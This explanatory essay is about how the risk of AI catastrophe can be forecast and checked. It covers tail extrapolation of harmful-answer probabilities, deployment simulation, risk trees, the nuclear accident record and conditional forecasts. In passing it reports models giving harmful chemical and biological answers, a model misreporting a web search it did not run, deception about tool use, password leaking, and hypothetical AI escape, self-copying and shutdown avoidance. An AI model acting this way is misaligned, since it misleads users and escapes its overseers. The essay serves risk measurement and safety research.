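Extrapolating from small events to large ones assumes that the same process produces both. A town with a century of records of rain floods can use them to estimate how high the river will rise once in a thousand years. But if there is a dam upstream, the worst flood may come from the dam breaking, and those records contain no information about that.

Like the broken dam, an AI catastrophe could have a different cause from ordinary incidents. Crashes of self-driving cars, fraud with cloned voices and harm from bad medical advice don't require an AI system to deliberately escape human control, or a person to use one to design a pathogen, and either of those events could lie far above the curve fitted to ordinary incidents. Didier Sornette, who studies the statistics of extreme events, calls outliers with their own mechanism "dragon kings". titotal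 expects that a curve fitted to deaths from AI so far would give a very low probability of extinction, but points out that the curve would describe current technology rather than the future systems that people worry about.

The curve could also overestimate how often large harms will occur. Some members of the LEAP panel expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before any event killed a tenth of humanity.

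### Forecasting rare failures of AI models

AI developers face a smaller version of this problem, in which they can check their extrapolations against outcomes. They may test a model on a thousand queries before release, while users later send it billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast how risky the worst query would be among up to 90,000.

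Jones and colleagues estimate each query's probability of producing a harmful answer, which they call the elicitation probability, *p*, rather than only recording whether it produced one. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a query that a model almost always refuses may still have a 0.1% chance of producing a harmful answer. The researchers fit a line to the ten riskiest test queries, assuming that −ln *p* falls by a constant factor each time the number of queries increases tenfold.

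Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a *p* of 0.01%, so −ln *p* is 9.2, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a *p* of 0.1%, so −ln *p* is 6.9. Increasing the number of queries tenfold multiplied −ln *p* by 0.75. Two more tenfold increases would bring it to 3.9, so the riskiest query in 100,000 should have a *p* of about 2%. The tester can make this forecast even if the model refused all 1,000 test queries when asked each one once.

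Jones and colleagues tried the method on four versions of Claude, with 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They compared it with a simpler method that fits a bell curve to the transformed probabilities of all the test queries. The table converts the average errors from a logarithmic scale into factors.

| Quantity forecast | Typical error, line through the riskiest queries | Typical error, bell curve |
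|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the riskiest query | Factor of 50 | Factor of 250 |
| Share of queries above a given elicitation probability | Factor of 6 to 7 | Factor of 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 test queries | Factor of 20 | Factor of 300 |

For the riskiest query, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, so the average error of 50 must come largely from a minority of very bad misses. The line underestimated the risk 34% of the time, and the bell curve did so 72% of the time. Fitting the whole distribution well therefore doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate of its tail.

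To save computation, most of these tests used the probability of one specific harmful sentence, although a model could give the same information in many other ways. A smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled complete answers and looked for a key term anywhere in them. Its typical error for the riskiest query was a factor of 1.5, over a total of 10,000 queries. None of the experiments covered deployments more than about a thousand times the size of the test. Going from 1,000 queries to the billions that users send each day would mean extrapolating by at least six orders of magnitude.

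Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found a way to estimate elicitation probabilities with less compute. They tested five safety-trained models on 313 harmful queries. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer to each query, it complied with 1.6% of them. When it answered each query 10,000 times, 74% of the queries produced at least one harmful answer.

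Instead of sampling so many answers, Angell and colleagues alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then correct for the change. This technique is called importance sampling. For each harmful answer, they calculate

weight = probability under the original model / probability under the altered model,

and then average over all the answers, counting harmless ones as zero. Suppose the altered model gives a harmful answer 20% of the time, and each such answer is 2,000 times less likely under the original model. Then 500 samples contain about 100 harmful answers, and the estimated risk is 0.2/2,000, or 1 in 10,000. The same number of samples from the original model would contain only 0.05 harmful answers on average. In their tests, the method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

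Their results also show that testing a single query can be very unreliable. The model Phi-4 had about a one in a million chance of giving a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes. After another AI reworded the question without trying to trick the model, the chance was 19%.

Angell and colleagues then used some of the queries to predict the highest risk among the others. If a fraction *f* of queries has a risk above some level, the chance that at least one of *n* new queries exceeds that level is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. With *f* at 1 in 10,000 and 10,000 new queries, that chance is 63%. The predictions were close, but the test was easy because the 7,725 queries consisted of 25 rewordings of each of 309 questions. They were split at random, so most of the "unseen" queries were rewordings of questions that also appeared among the queries used for the prediction.

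### Training a model to fail predictably

The straight-line forecast does worse when deployment includes a kind of query that the test didn't. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) used real user prompts marked as toxic to apply the forecast to eleven language models, where the risk was a response that began with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models.

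Schwarzer and Niekum divide the forecast error into three parts. The first is noise from having only a few high scores. The second comes from curvature in the tail, which can make the forecast too high or too low. The third comes from rare kinds of input that are missing from the test, and it always makes the forecast too low. In one of their experiments, adversarial prompts make up 0.32% of prompts. A test of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none, and a curve fitted to the ordinary prompts can't show how the model responds to adversarial ones. A deployment of 891 prompts contains almost three on average.

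Their solution is to change the model instead of the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small "test" set and a large "deployment" set, use the test set to forecast the highest risks in the deployment set, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast's error. This training could also make a model more predictable by making it more dangerous. In one version without a safeguard against this, the forecasts improved, but the highest chance of the model leaking a secret password rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main version therefore allows only changes that push risk scores down.

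In the password experiment, this training reduced the squared forecast error on new prompts by a factor of about 60. In a simulated maze with rare traps, it reduced the error by a factor of 14. On the toxic prompts, a version designed to change the model as little as possible reduced the error by a factor of 3.2. The largest language model trained in these experiments had 8 billion parameters, and the method needs deployment-sized data during training. A developer who doesn't know that a type of attack exists can't include it in that data.

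### Predictions checked against real use

OpenAI has tested forecasts of this kind on real releases. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took users' conversations with an earlier model and had the new model write the next reply. An AI grader measured how often the replies fell into 20 categories of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. After release, the same grader measured the rates in real conversations. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

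The correlation between the predicted and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 combinations of category and release. Most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. When a rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5 between models, the method predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time.

The correlation partly reflects the fact that some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others, which a forecaster could also exploit by repeating the previous model's rates. Williams and colleagues fixed their predictions for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes. Their simulation was more accurate than repeating the old rates in 11 of 20 categories, but no better on average. Among the 11 categories where rates had changed by at least a factor of 1.5, it was more accurate in 8. Because the same grader produced both the predictions and the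 outcomes, the comparison also can't detect misbehaviour that the grader always misses.

The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, 21 times as high. Most of the error came from differences between the simulated and real software. Without these differences, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5.

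The rule of three still limits what such a simulation can find. OpenAI calculates that a sample of 100,000 conversations has a 95% chance of including a behaviour that occurs in 0.003% of conversations. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including it.

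These experiments validate forecasts of how often a model will give certain kinds of answer to queries from a known distribution, but not forecasts of harm in the world. For a harmful answer to cause deaths, someone has to act on it, obtain materials, avoid being caught and succeed. Williams and colleagues could check their predictions within weeks because misbehaviour happens every day. No comparable record exists for the later steps, so analysts have to estimate the probability of each one and multiply.

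### Multiplying the probabilities of component failures

Nuclear engineers have been multiplying such probabilities since the 1970s, using a method called probabilistic risk assessment. The resulting studies contain many event trees and fault trees (Lochbaum, 2017, *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*). An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a burst pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system works. A fault tree starts with the failure of a system and works backwards to the combinations of broken parts that could cause it.

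Suppose a pipe bursts once in 1,000 years, and the reactor core then melts only if two backup pumps both fail. If each pump fails 1% of the time and the failures are independent, the core melts with a probability of

1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1 in 10 million per year.

The analyst can estimate all three inputs from ordinary maintenance records. But if a flood disables both pumps in one out of 1,000 emergencies, the risk rises to about 1 in 900,000. The tree then underestimates the risk by a factor of 11, even though each pump's failure rate has hardly changed.

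The same mistake can happen in forecasts of human events. titotal recalls that in 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, by assuming he had a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages. But a candidate who survives one stage is probably stronger than expected and so more likely to survive the next. If Trump's chance had been 50% at the first stage and 80% at each of the other five, his overall chance would have been 16%.

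Independent errors in the inputs also compound. If each of six probabilities is uncertain by a factor of three in either direction, their product is uncertain by a factor of about 15.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes using the method for general-purpose AI because current assessments often rely on selective tests and undocumented assumptions. A tree would at least make the assumptions visible, so people who disagree about the overall estimate could find the step they disagree on. But there are no long records of how often AI safeguards fail, and safeguards that rely on similar models may all fail for the same reason. Unlike a flood, an attacker can also look for a route that gets past all of them.

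### Predicted and observed accidents

Nuclear power is one of two industries that have had enough accidents to test their predictions against. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) compares the official figures with a history of 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). The number of accidents in that history depends on whether the three Fukushima meltdowns count as one accident or three.

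Space Shuttles flew 135 missions, and two shuttles were lost, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the Challenger accident, found that estimates of the risk of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 flights among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers.

The table uses 15,000 reactor-years, the figure most favourable to the nuclear industry. Its last column shows the 95% interval for the true rate if accidents are independent.

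| Event | Predicted rate | Expected events | Observed events | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor core damage | 1 in 10,000 reactor-years | 1.5 | 3 (Fukushima as one) | 1 in 24,000 to 1 in 1,700 |
| | | | 5 (Fukushima as three) | 1 in 9,200 to 1 in 1,300 |
| Large release of radioactivity | 1 in 100,000 reactor-years | 0.15 | 2 (Fukushima as one) | 1 in 62,000 to 1 in 2,100 |
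| | | | 4 (Fukushima as three) | 1 in 14,000 to 1 in 1,500 |
| Loss of a shuttle, managers | 1 in 100,000 flights | 0.001 | 2 | 1 in 560 to 1 in 19 |
| Loss of a shuttle, engineers | 1 in 100 flights | 1.35 | 2 | Same |

The shuttle managers were clearly wrong, because their figure implied only about a one-in-a-million chance of losing two or more shuttles. The engineers' estimate fits the record well, since it implies a 39% chance of at least two losses. But the record is also consistent with a loss rate of 1 in 500 or 1 in 20, so it doesn't confirm the engineers' estimate.

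The nuclear record is harder to interpret. With 1.5 core-damage accidents expected, three or more would happen by chance 19% of the time, and five or more 2% of the time. Counting five treats the three Fukushima meltdowns as independent, although the same tsunami caused them all. The two large releases are stronger evidence that the predicted rate was too low, because if it was right, the chance of two or more was only 1%. But one of them was Chernobyl, whose Soviet design was very different from that of most Western reactors. Excluding Chernobyl leaves one release, and the chance of at least one was about 14%.

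Lower predictions fit the accident record much worse. If the true rate of core damage were 1 in 100,000 reactor-years, the chance of three or more accidents would be about 0.05%. *Estimating the Frequency of Nuclear Accidents* (Raju, 2016) concludes that the record rules out the industry's analyses with very high confidence, even after allowing for reasonable differences in safety standards between periods and regions.

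The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has disputed such comparisons. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) answers critics who pointed out after Fukushima that the assessments gave much lower accident rates than global statistics. George Apostolakis, the commissioner who initiated the project, was concerned that this criticism rested on an oversimplified analysis. A global average combines plants with different designs, operators and natural hazards, whereas a risk assessment usually covers one plant.

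The accident rate has also changed. SGR's *Statistically assessing of the risks of commercial nuclear energy* reports that events causing more than $20 million in damage became much less frequent after Chernobyl, and that their rate has since stayed roughly constant. This may be partly because engineers learn from accidents. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) notes that after the loss of control at an experimental reactor in Idaho, designers had to make reactors whose reaction slows down as power rises. Each accident therefore happens at a plant that is supposed to differ from the last one, so the combined record is less relevant to any particular plant.

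This defence also removes the evidence that could confirm the industry's lowest risk estimates. According to the campaign group WISE International's *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*, the maker of the EPR, a newer reactor design, put the design's risk of core damage at one in 1.6 million reactor-years. By the rule of three, supporting that figure would take 4.8 million reactor-years without an accident, or 12,000 years for a world fleet of 400 EPRs.

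Fault trees are more useful for comparing risks within a plant than for estimating its total risk. Lochbaum notes that operators use them to decide which parts to inspect and test most. An error that affects every branch equally leaves this ranking unchanged but makes the total wrong. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, similarly find the method weakest at estimating the absolute level of risk, and recommend combining it with accident statistics. Forecasters of AI catastrophe are trying to estimate the absolute level, and they have no accident statistics to combine with the method.

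### When the argument itself may be wrong

A calculation can be arithmetically correct and still leave out something important. In 1954, American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to release about 6 megatons of energy. It released 15, because a form of lithium they had treated as inert also fuelled the explosion.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that any very small probability has to include the chance of such an error. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the event that the argument for the small probability is sound. Then

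P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*).

Safety analyses usually report only P(*X* | *A*), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is right. Suppose this probability is one in a million and the argument has a 1% chance of being wrong. The overall probability of catastrophe then depends mostly on how likely catastrophe is if the argument is wrong.

| Risk if the argument is wrong | Total risk |
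|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 11 in a million |
| 1 in 100 | 101 in a million |
| 1 in 10 | 1,001 in a million |

A calculation might put the risk of catastrophe at one in a million, with a 1% chance that the argument behind it is wrong. If the risk would be 1% without a sound argument, the total risk is about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the claimed figure. A better calculation that gave one in a billion would lower the total by only about 1%. The total would fall to one in a million only if the chance that the argument is wrong were below 1 in 10,000.

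The formula does not give the risk if the argument fails. A mistake in the proof that a bridge is safe doesn't make the bridge likely to fall, since most bridges stand. The sensible estimate in that case is the one we would have made without the argument, which for bridges we can base on a long record. For AI catastrophe, people's estimates can depend heavily on how the question is worded. titotal describes a survey in which members of the public put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 2%. When other respondents first saw examples of very unlikely events and gave their answer as "1 in X", the median was 1 in 30 million.

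People can also easily set the figure too high out of modesty. titotal imagines someone who knows little about volcanoes and therefore gives a 5% chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a giant eruption within 50 years, when the scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. The formula can also lower an estimate. If an argument implies a 50% risk of catastrophe but has a 30% chance of being wrong, in which case the risk is 1%, the total risk is about 35%.

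If there is a 1% chance that the models' reasoning is wrong, and the risk in that case is 1%, AIRO's forecast of 0.01% for the next 12 months would roughly double to 0.02%. But a good forecaster should already have allowed for mistakes in the reasoning, and adding that allowance again would count it twice. Readers can't tell from a published probability alone whether it includes this allowance.

The chance that a safety argument is wrong is easier to test than the chance of a catastrophe, because flawed arguments are far more common. Someone could collect similar old safety arguments and check how many failed. By the rule of three, we would need about 300 arguments that all passed thorough checking to support a failure rate below 1%, and about 30,000 to support a rate below 1 in 10,000.

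## Conditional forecasts

A conditional forecast is the probability of an outcome given that a stated condition holds, such as the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 if AI progresses unusually fast. The formula for a possibly flawed argument combines two such probabilities, the risk if the argument is right and the risk if it is wrong, but forecasters also publish them on their own. Policymakers have more use for conditional forecasts than for unconditional ones because they want to know what would raise or lower the risk. However, conditional forecasts are harder to check, since the condition may never hold.

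### Scoring a forecast whose condition may fail

If the condition isn't met, the forecast is void, and betting markets refund buyers. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, by the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, describes a $0.12 contract on whether Dynomight will come out against the sweetener aspartame by 2027, on condition that Dynomight gives up the pseudonym. If Dynomight keeps it, buyers get their $0.12 back. If Dynomight gives it up, the contract pays $1 if Dynomight comes out against aspartame by 2027 and nothing otherwise.

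A tester can treat scores the same way. Let *X* = 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier penalty becomes

*X* × (*p* − *y*)².

If the condition holds with probability *c* and the true conditional probability is *q*, the expected penalty for a forecast of *p* is *c* × [(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)]. As long as their forecasts don't influence whether the condition holds, forecasters still do best by reporting what they believe.

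However, only a fraction *c* of the questions will produce a score:

questions to ask = resolved questions needed / *c*.

Detecting that a forecast of 0.1% is three times too low takes about 3,000 resolved questions. A conditional forecast resolves only if its condition holds, so if that happens one time in ten, the tester has to ask 30,000 questions. Forecasts of what will happen if the condition fails resolve nine times out of ten, so the tester will learn much more about the accuracy of forecasts for normal circumstances than for unusual ones.

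AI forecasters' good results on ordinary questions may not carry over to conditional ones. Alexander reports that, about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions and found them significantly worse, as if they did not quite understand the concept. In November 2026, the experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind the best superforecasters.

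### Epidemics caused by people

The most detailed conditional forecasts of a disaster involving AI concern biology. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 skilled generalist forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then estimated it again for thirteen scenarios in which language models reached some capability by early 2026, and for scenarios with safeguards.

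One capability was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, the test has 322 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory problems and was developed with 57 virologists.

| Condition | Median expert's risk for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the top team on the virology test | 1.5% |
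| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| Same, but with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards were AI companies' measures against jailbreaking (tricking a model into giving forbidden answers) and a legal requirement that companies selling synthetic DNA and RNA screen their customers and orders. The experts expected these to remove about 90% of the added risk.

The second and third rows are hard to reconcile. Half of non-experts being able to make influenza seems much more dangerous than a high test score, yet the median estimate for it is 0.25 percentage points lower. With 46 respondents, that gap may be noise, but it suggests the figures are rough.

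Most participants did not expect AI to match the top virologists until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. The condition for the 1.5% forecast, as worded, has therefore been met, and the forecast will resolve at the end of 2028. The probability of a year without such an epidemic is 98.5% under this forecast and 99.7% under the baseline. After such a year, someone who had found the two equally credible should be 49.7% confident in the 1.5% forecast.

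A proper test would take much longer, about 370 independent years with the condition in force. Over that period, a risk of 0.3% a year would produce 1.1 epidemics on average, and a risk of 1.5% would produce 5.6. A tester who rejected the lower figure after four or more epidemics would be wrong less than 3% of the time if the risk were 0.3%, and would detect the higher risk 80% of the time if it were 1.5%. With much less than 370 years, no cut-off would detect the higher risk that often while keeping false alarms below 5%.

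*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates the risk with a simple model based on historical cases and expert judgement. In this model, if AI raised by 10 percentage points the share of science and engineering graduates who can synthesize a pathogen as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan attacks, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. This supports the experts' view that the increase would be several-fold, though less strongly than an independent measurement would, because the model also relies on expert judgement.

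### Faster progress than expected

AIRO's conditional forecasts use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. AIRO's models first forecast the highest score that any AI will reach in six months, then estimate the risks for different scores. In September 2026, their median forecast for 10 March 2027 was 176. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the ensemble's forecast of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42 when each model assumed a score at the 75th percentile of its own forecast. Multiplying the headline figure of 0.47% by 1.42 gives about 0.67%.

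The increase from 0.47% to 0.67% is modest and would be very hard to confirm from outcomes. Distinguishing the two probabilities would take about 9,000 independent worlds in which the score reached the 75th percentile. The models forecast only a 25% chance of that, so a tester would need about 36,000 worlds in total.

The human panel expects a larger difference, but between two more extreme scenarios. In the slow-progress scenario, AI is only a capable assistant by 2030, while in the rapid-progress scenario it matches or surpasses the best people at both cognitive and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 is 0.08% with slow progress and 1% with rapid progress.

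### Conditional probabilities and causal effects

A conditional forecast describes the worlds in which its condition holds, and those worlds may differ in other ways too. These figures may therefore not isolate the effect of faster progress. The same limit applies to the preliminary AIRO forecasts conditional on policies that the institute has published.

Suppose a government is considering an emergency law on AI that would halve the risk of catastrophe. It is more likely to pass the law after warning signs, such as AI systems escaping their developers' control, but catastrophes are also more likely then. The table covers 10,000 imaginary worlds, 2,000 of which have warning signs.

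| | Worlds with the law | Catastrophes | Worlds without the law | Catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning signs | 1,600 | 40 (2.5%) | 400 | 20 (5%) |
| No warning signs | 800 | 2 (0.25%) | 7,200 | 36 (0.5%) |
| All | 2,400 | 42 (1.75%) | 7,600 | 56 (0.74%) |

The law halves the risk in both kinds of world. Yet the probability of catastrophe is 1.75% in worlds with the law and 0.74% in worlds without it, because most worlds where the law passes were already in danger. The risk would be 0.7% if the law passed in every world and 1.4% if it passed in none.

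A forecaster who said 1.75% and 0.74% would be perfectly calibrated, and no other pair of answers would score better. But a government that treated the difference between these forecasts as the law's effect would reject a law that saves lives. A longer track record can't correct this mistake, because the forecasts correctly answer the question asked.

This problem has been the main objection to futarchy, the economist Robin Hanson's proposal to choose policies with conditional betting markets. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* gives an example in which the market links Hillary Clinton's election to a nuclear attack on the United States only because both depend on whether Kim Jong-Un is still in power. Dynomight made the same point in 2022 in *Prediction market does not imply causation*.

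Similarly, experts who imagined an AI matching the top team on the virology test by early 2026 may have pictured AI advancing quickly in every field. If so, part of the increase in their risk estimate from 0.3% to 1.5% would reflect that wider progress. Training a model to do badly on this one test would not bring the risk back down.

### Deciding at random

If a coin toss decided whether each world passed the law, warning signs would be equally common in worlds with and without it, and the conditional forecasts would be 0.7% and 1.4%, reflecting the law's true effect. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, his reply to Dynomight, Hanson notes that prices conditional on random decisions solve the problem.

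A government is unlikely to decide at random whether to pass an emergency law. It could announce that it will decide 5% of cases at random and ask for forecasts that apply only to those cases, but 95% of the forecasts would then be void, so the tester would need 20 times as many. This method could work for frequent, small decisions, such as which AI developers to inspect first, but not for a law that a country passes once.

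Random decisions also help when forecasts influence the choice. Suppose policy A has a 40% chance of causing an accident and policy B has a 90% chance, and a regulator always adopts the policy with the lower forecast. An honest forecaster gets policy A adopted and has an expected Brier penalty of 0.24. A forecaster who falsely gives A a 95% chance and honestly gives B a 90% chance gets B adopted and has an expected penalty of only 0.09. The false forecast goes unscored because the regulator never tries policy A.

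*Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains that a rule giving every option some chance of adoption can restore the incentive to be honest, if the scoring accounts for those chances. *Replication Markets* (2020) applies this to forecasts of whether scientific findings will replicate, when researchers can afford to repeat only a few studies. If each study has a 5% chance of selection, the market multiplies payoffs by 20 for the studies that are repeated. Forecasters then have the same reason to be careful about every study. However, the larger payoffs do not increase the number of studies repeated, so 95% of the forecasts still go unchecked.

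### Adding more conditions

Another remedy is to include the common cause in the condition. In the example, forecasters could give separate probabilities for worlds with and without warning signs. After warning signs, they would put the risk at 2.5% with the law and 5% without it. Otherwise, they would put it at 0.25% and 0.5%. Either comparison shows that the law halves the risk.

Alexander reports that experts see this as a way for AI to make causal forecasts. Ten yes-or-no variables have 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a person to consider separately but manageable for an AI system. At least one company tries something similar, though no study has measured how well it works. Another approach is to tell the system which question it is answering. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* directs customers to a separate tool when they control the condition.

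These methods work only if the forecaster includes the right variables. Leaving out an important common cause will distort the comparison, and so will including a variable that the law itself changes. For example, if the law works by preventing small accidents, comparing only worlds with the same number of small accidents would hide its benefit.

Extra conditions also make forecasts much harder to check, because only one of the 1,024 combinations will happen. If all are equally likely, it would take about 3 million questions to test whether a 0.1% forecast for one combination is accurate or the true probability is 0.3%.

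### Replaying a simulated world

In a computer game, a tester can observe both branches. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which civilizations build cities, develop technology and fight wars. Forecasters read a report on a game at turn 60 and predict its state at later points up to turn 270. To test a causal forecast, the researchers copy the saved game, change one thing and let the copy continue.

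Two pilot experiments changed a civilization's government to a republic or gave it 500 gold. Nine models made new forecasts that took the change into account. For both changes, every model's new forecasts were on average closer than its original ones to what happened in the altered games.

A control experiment was less encouraging. Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.169 without a condition and 0.165 with a meaningless one, so the word "if" alone had little effect. With the real change of government as the condition, the score worsened to 0.360, which shows that the model was responding to the condition's content. Lee and colleagues describe the pilots as demonstrations, and the pilots are too limited to show how well AI systems forecast causal effects.

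The same method could produce enough examples of rare disasters to study. Researchers could replay one starting position thousands of times with different random events, then compare a forecast of 0.1% with how often the disaster occurred. Lee and colleagues propose such replays as a future extension.

*Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026), a companion study, gives a reason for caution about the most capable models. In it, models forecast a range of possible values for quantities such as the size of a civilization's treasury. Models with higher scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index made better forecasts at the shortest horizon (a correlation of 0.67) but worse ones at the longest (−0.42). These models detected accelerating growth and extended it too far, so their upper estimates were much too high when the growth collapsed. The same pattern appeared in data on COVID-19,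 measles, house prices and hyperinflation.

AIRO chooses its models by the same index. Its catastrophe questions have yes-or-no answers, and on such questions in Freeciv the more capable models did better even at long horizons. But the weakness could still matter, because a forecast that assumes rapid AI progress depends on judging whether that progress will continue and what might interrupt it. The models in the study scored between 114 and 155 on the index, well below the 176 that AIRO's models forecast by March 2027, and newer models may behave differently.

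It is also unclear how well skill at forecasting Freeciv games predicts skill at forecasting real events. Across 30 models, the correlation between accuracy in the game and accuracy on ForecastBench's real-world dataset questions was 0.43. People facing an AI emergency would adapt, unlike the game's civilizations, which follow fixed rules. Alexander argues that the game can still be useful for comparing ordinary, conditional and causal forecasts, because the differences between them may be similar in both settings.

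### Coherence

Some checks need neither a catastrophe nor a simulation. The simplest is arithmetic. If *Y* is the outcome and *X* the condition, then

P(*Y*) = *c* × P(*Y* | *X*) + (1 − *c*) × P(*Y* | not *X*).

The forecasts for the two branches, weighted by each branch's probability, must average to the unconditional forecast. In the biology study, the forecasts were 0.3% overall and 1.5% given the virology result. These are compatible only if the chance of that result by early 2026 was at most 20%, since a higher chance would push the average above 0.3% even with no risk in the other branch. This fits the experts' view that the result would probably come after 2030.

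The human panel's forecasts allow a similar check. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, each row of the table would imply a probability of rapid progress.

| AI catastrophe | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Unconditional | Implied chance of rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.3% | 24% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% | 2% | 25% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5% | 38% |

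All three rows have the same condition, progress by 2030, so the last column should contain the same number in each. The first two numbers are close. The third is higher, but this is weak evidence of a mistake. Progress could also fall between the two scenarios, and group medians don't have to satisfy the formula even if every member's forecasts do. Checking each person's answers separately would be a better test.

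Incoherence means that at least one forecast in a set is wrong, but coherent forecasts can all be wrong too, since multiplying every risk in the table by ten would leave the last column unchanged.

### Whether the condition occurs

A tester can also score forecasts of the condition itself. The virology experts' forecasts of their condition were poor. The first such forecast from AIRO's models, of the highest capability score, will resolve in March 2027, and another will resolve every six months after that.

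But people who agree about the condition may disagree about what follows from it. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together one group sceptical of existential risk from AI and one concerned about it. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. If an existential catastrophe requires AI that powerful, the sceptics' 0.12% risk by 2100 becomes about 0.13% given such AI, and the concerned group's 20% becomes about 23%. Because the two groups thought such AI about equally likely, its arrival would be little evidence of which group is right.

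Karger and Kuusela (2026) found something similar in forecasts of AI's economic effects. Experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how fast it would arrive.

### Whether forecasters update as they said

The 2023 project also made a third test possible, because participants stated how much the answer to each of their near-term questions, or "cruxes", would change their view of the long-run risk. The Forecasting Research Institute uses two hypothetical cases to illustrate how informative the better cruxes were.

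| | Current risk | Chance the crux happens | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 1% | 20% | 3.37% | 0.41% |
| Concerned participant | 25% | 20% | 6.2% | 29.7% |

Once a crux resolves, the institute can ask the participants for new forecasts, which gives one observation per participant without waiting until 2100. If the sceptic's crux happens and the sceptic still says 1%, their conditional forecast was a poor guide to what would change their mind. A sceptic who moves to 3.37%, as they forecast, has been consistent, though both the old and new figures could be far from the truth.

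The participants did not expect any single answer to settle the dispute. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. They expected the answer to shrink the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Discussion had also changed their forecasts little. The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because AI risk got more attention after GPT-4's release.

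Most of the cruxes will resolve in 2030, but a study of laboratory work already has some results. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters about a trial in which 153 novices attempted tasks involved in making a virus (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median forecaster expected 27% of those with access to language models to complete all three core tasks. Only 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% of those who had just the internet, and the difference was not statistically significant.

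The median forecaster put the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 1.3% if 50% of participants in such a trial succeeded, and at 0.3% if 5% did. Among the 65 people who answered a second survey after seeing the real results, the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of the 65, 26 lowered their forecasts, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The new median is close to the earlier forecast for a 5% success rate, but the trial produced a low result, so it did not test whether forecasters would raise their forecasts as far as 1.3% after a high one.

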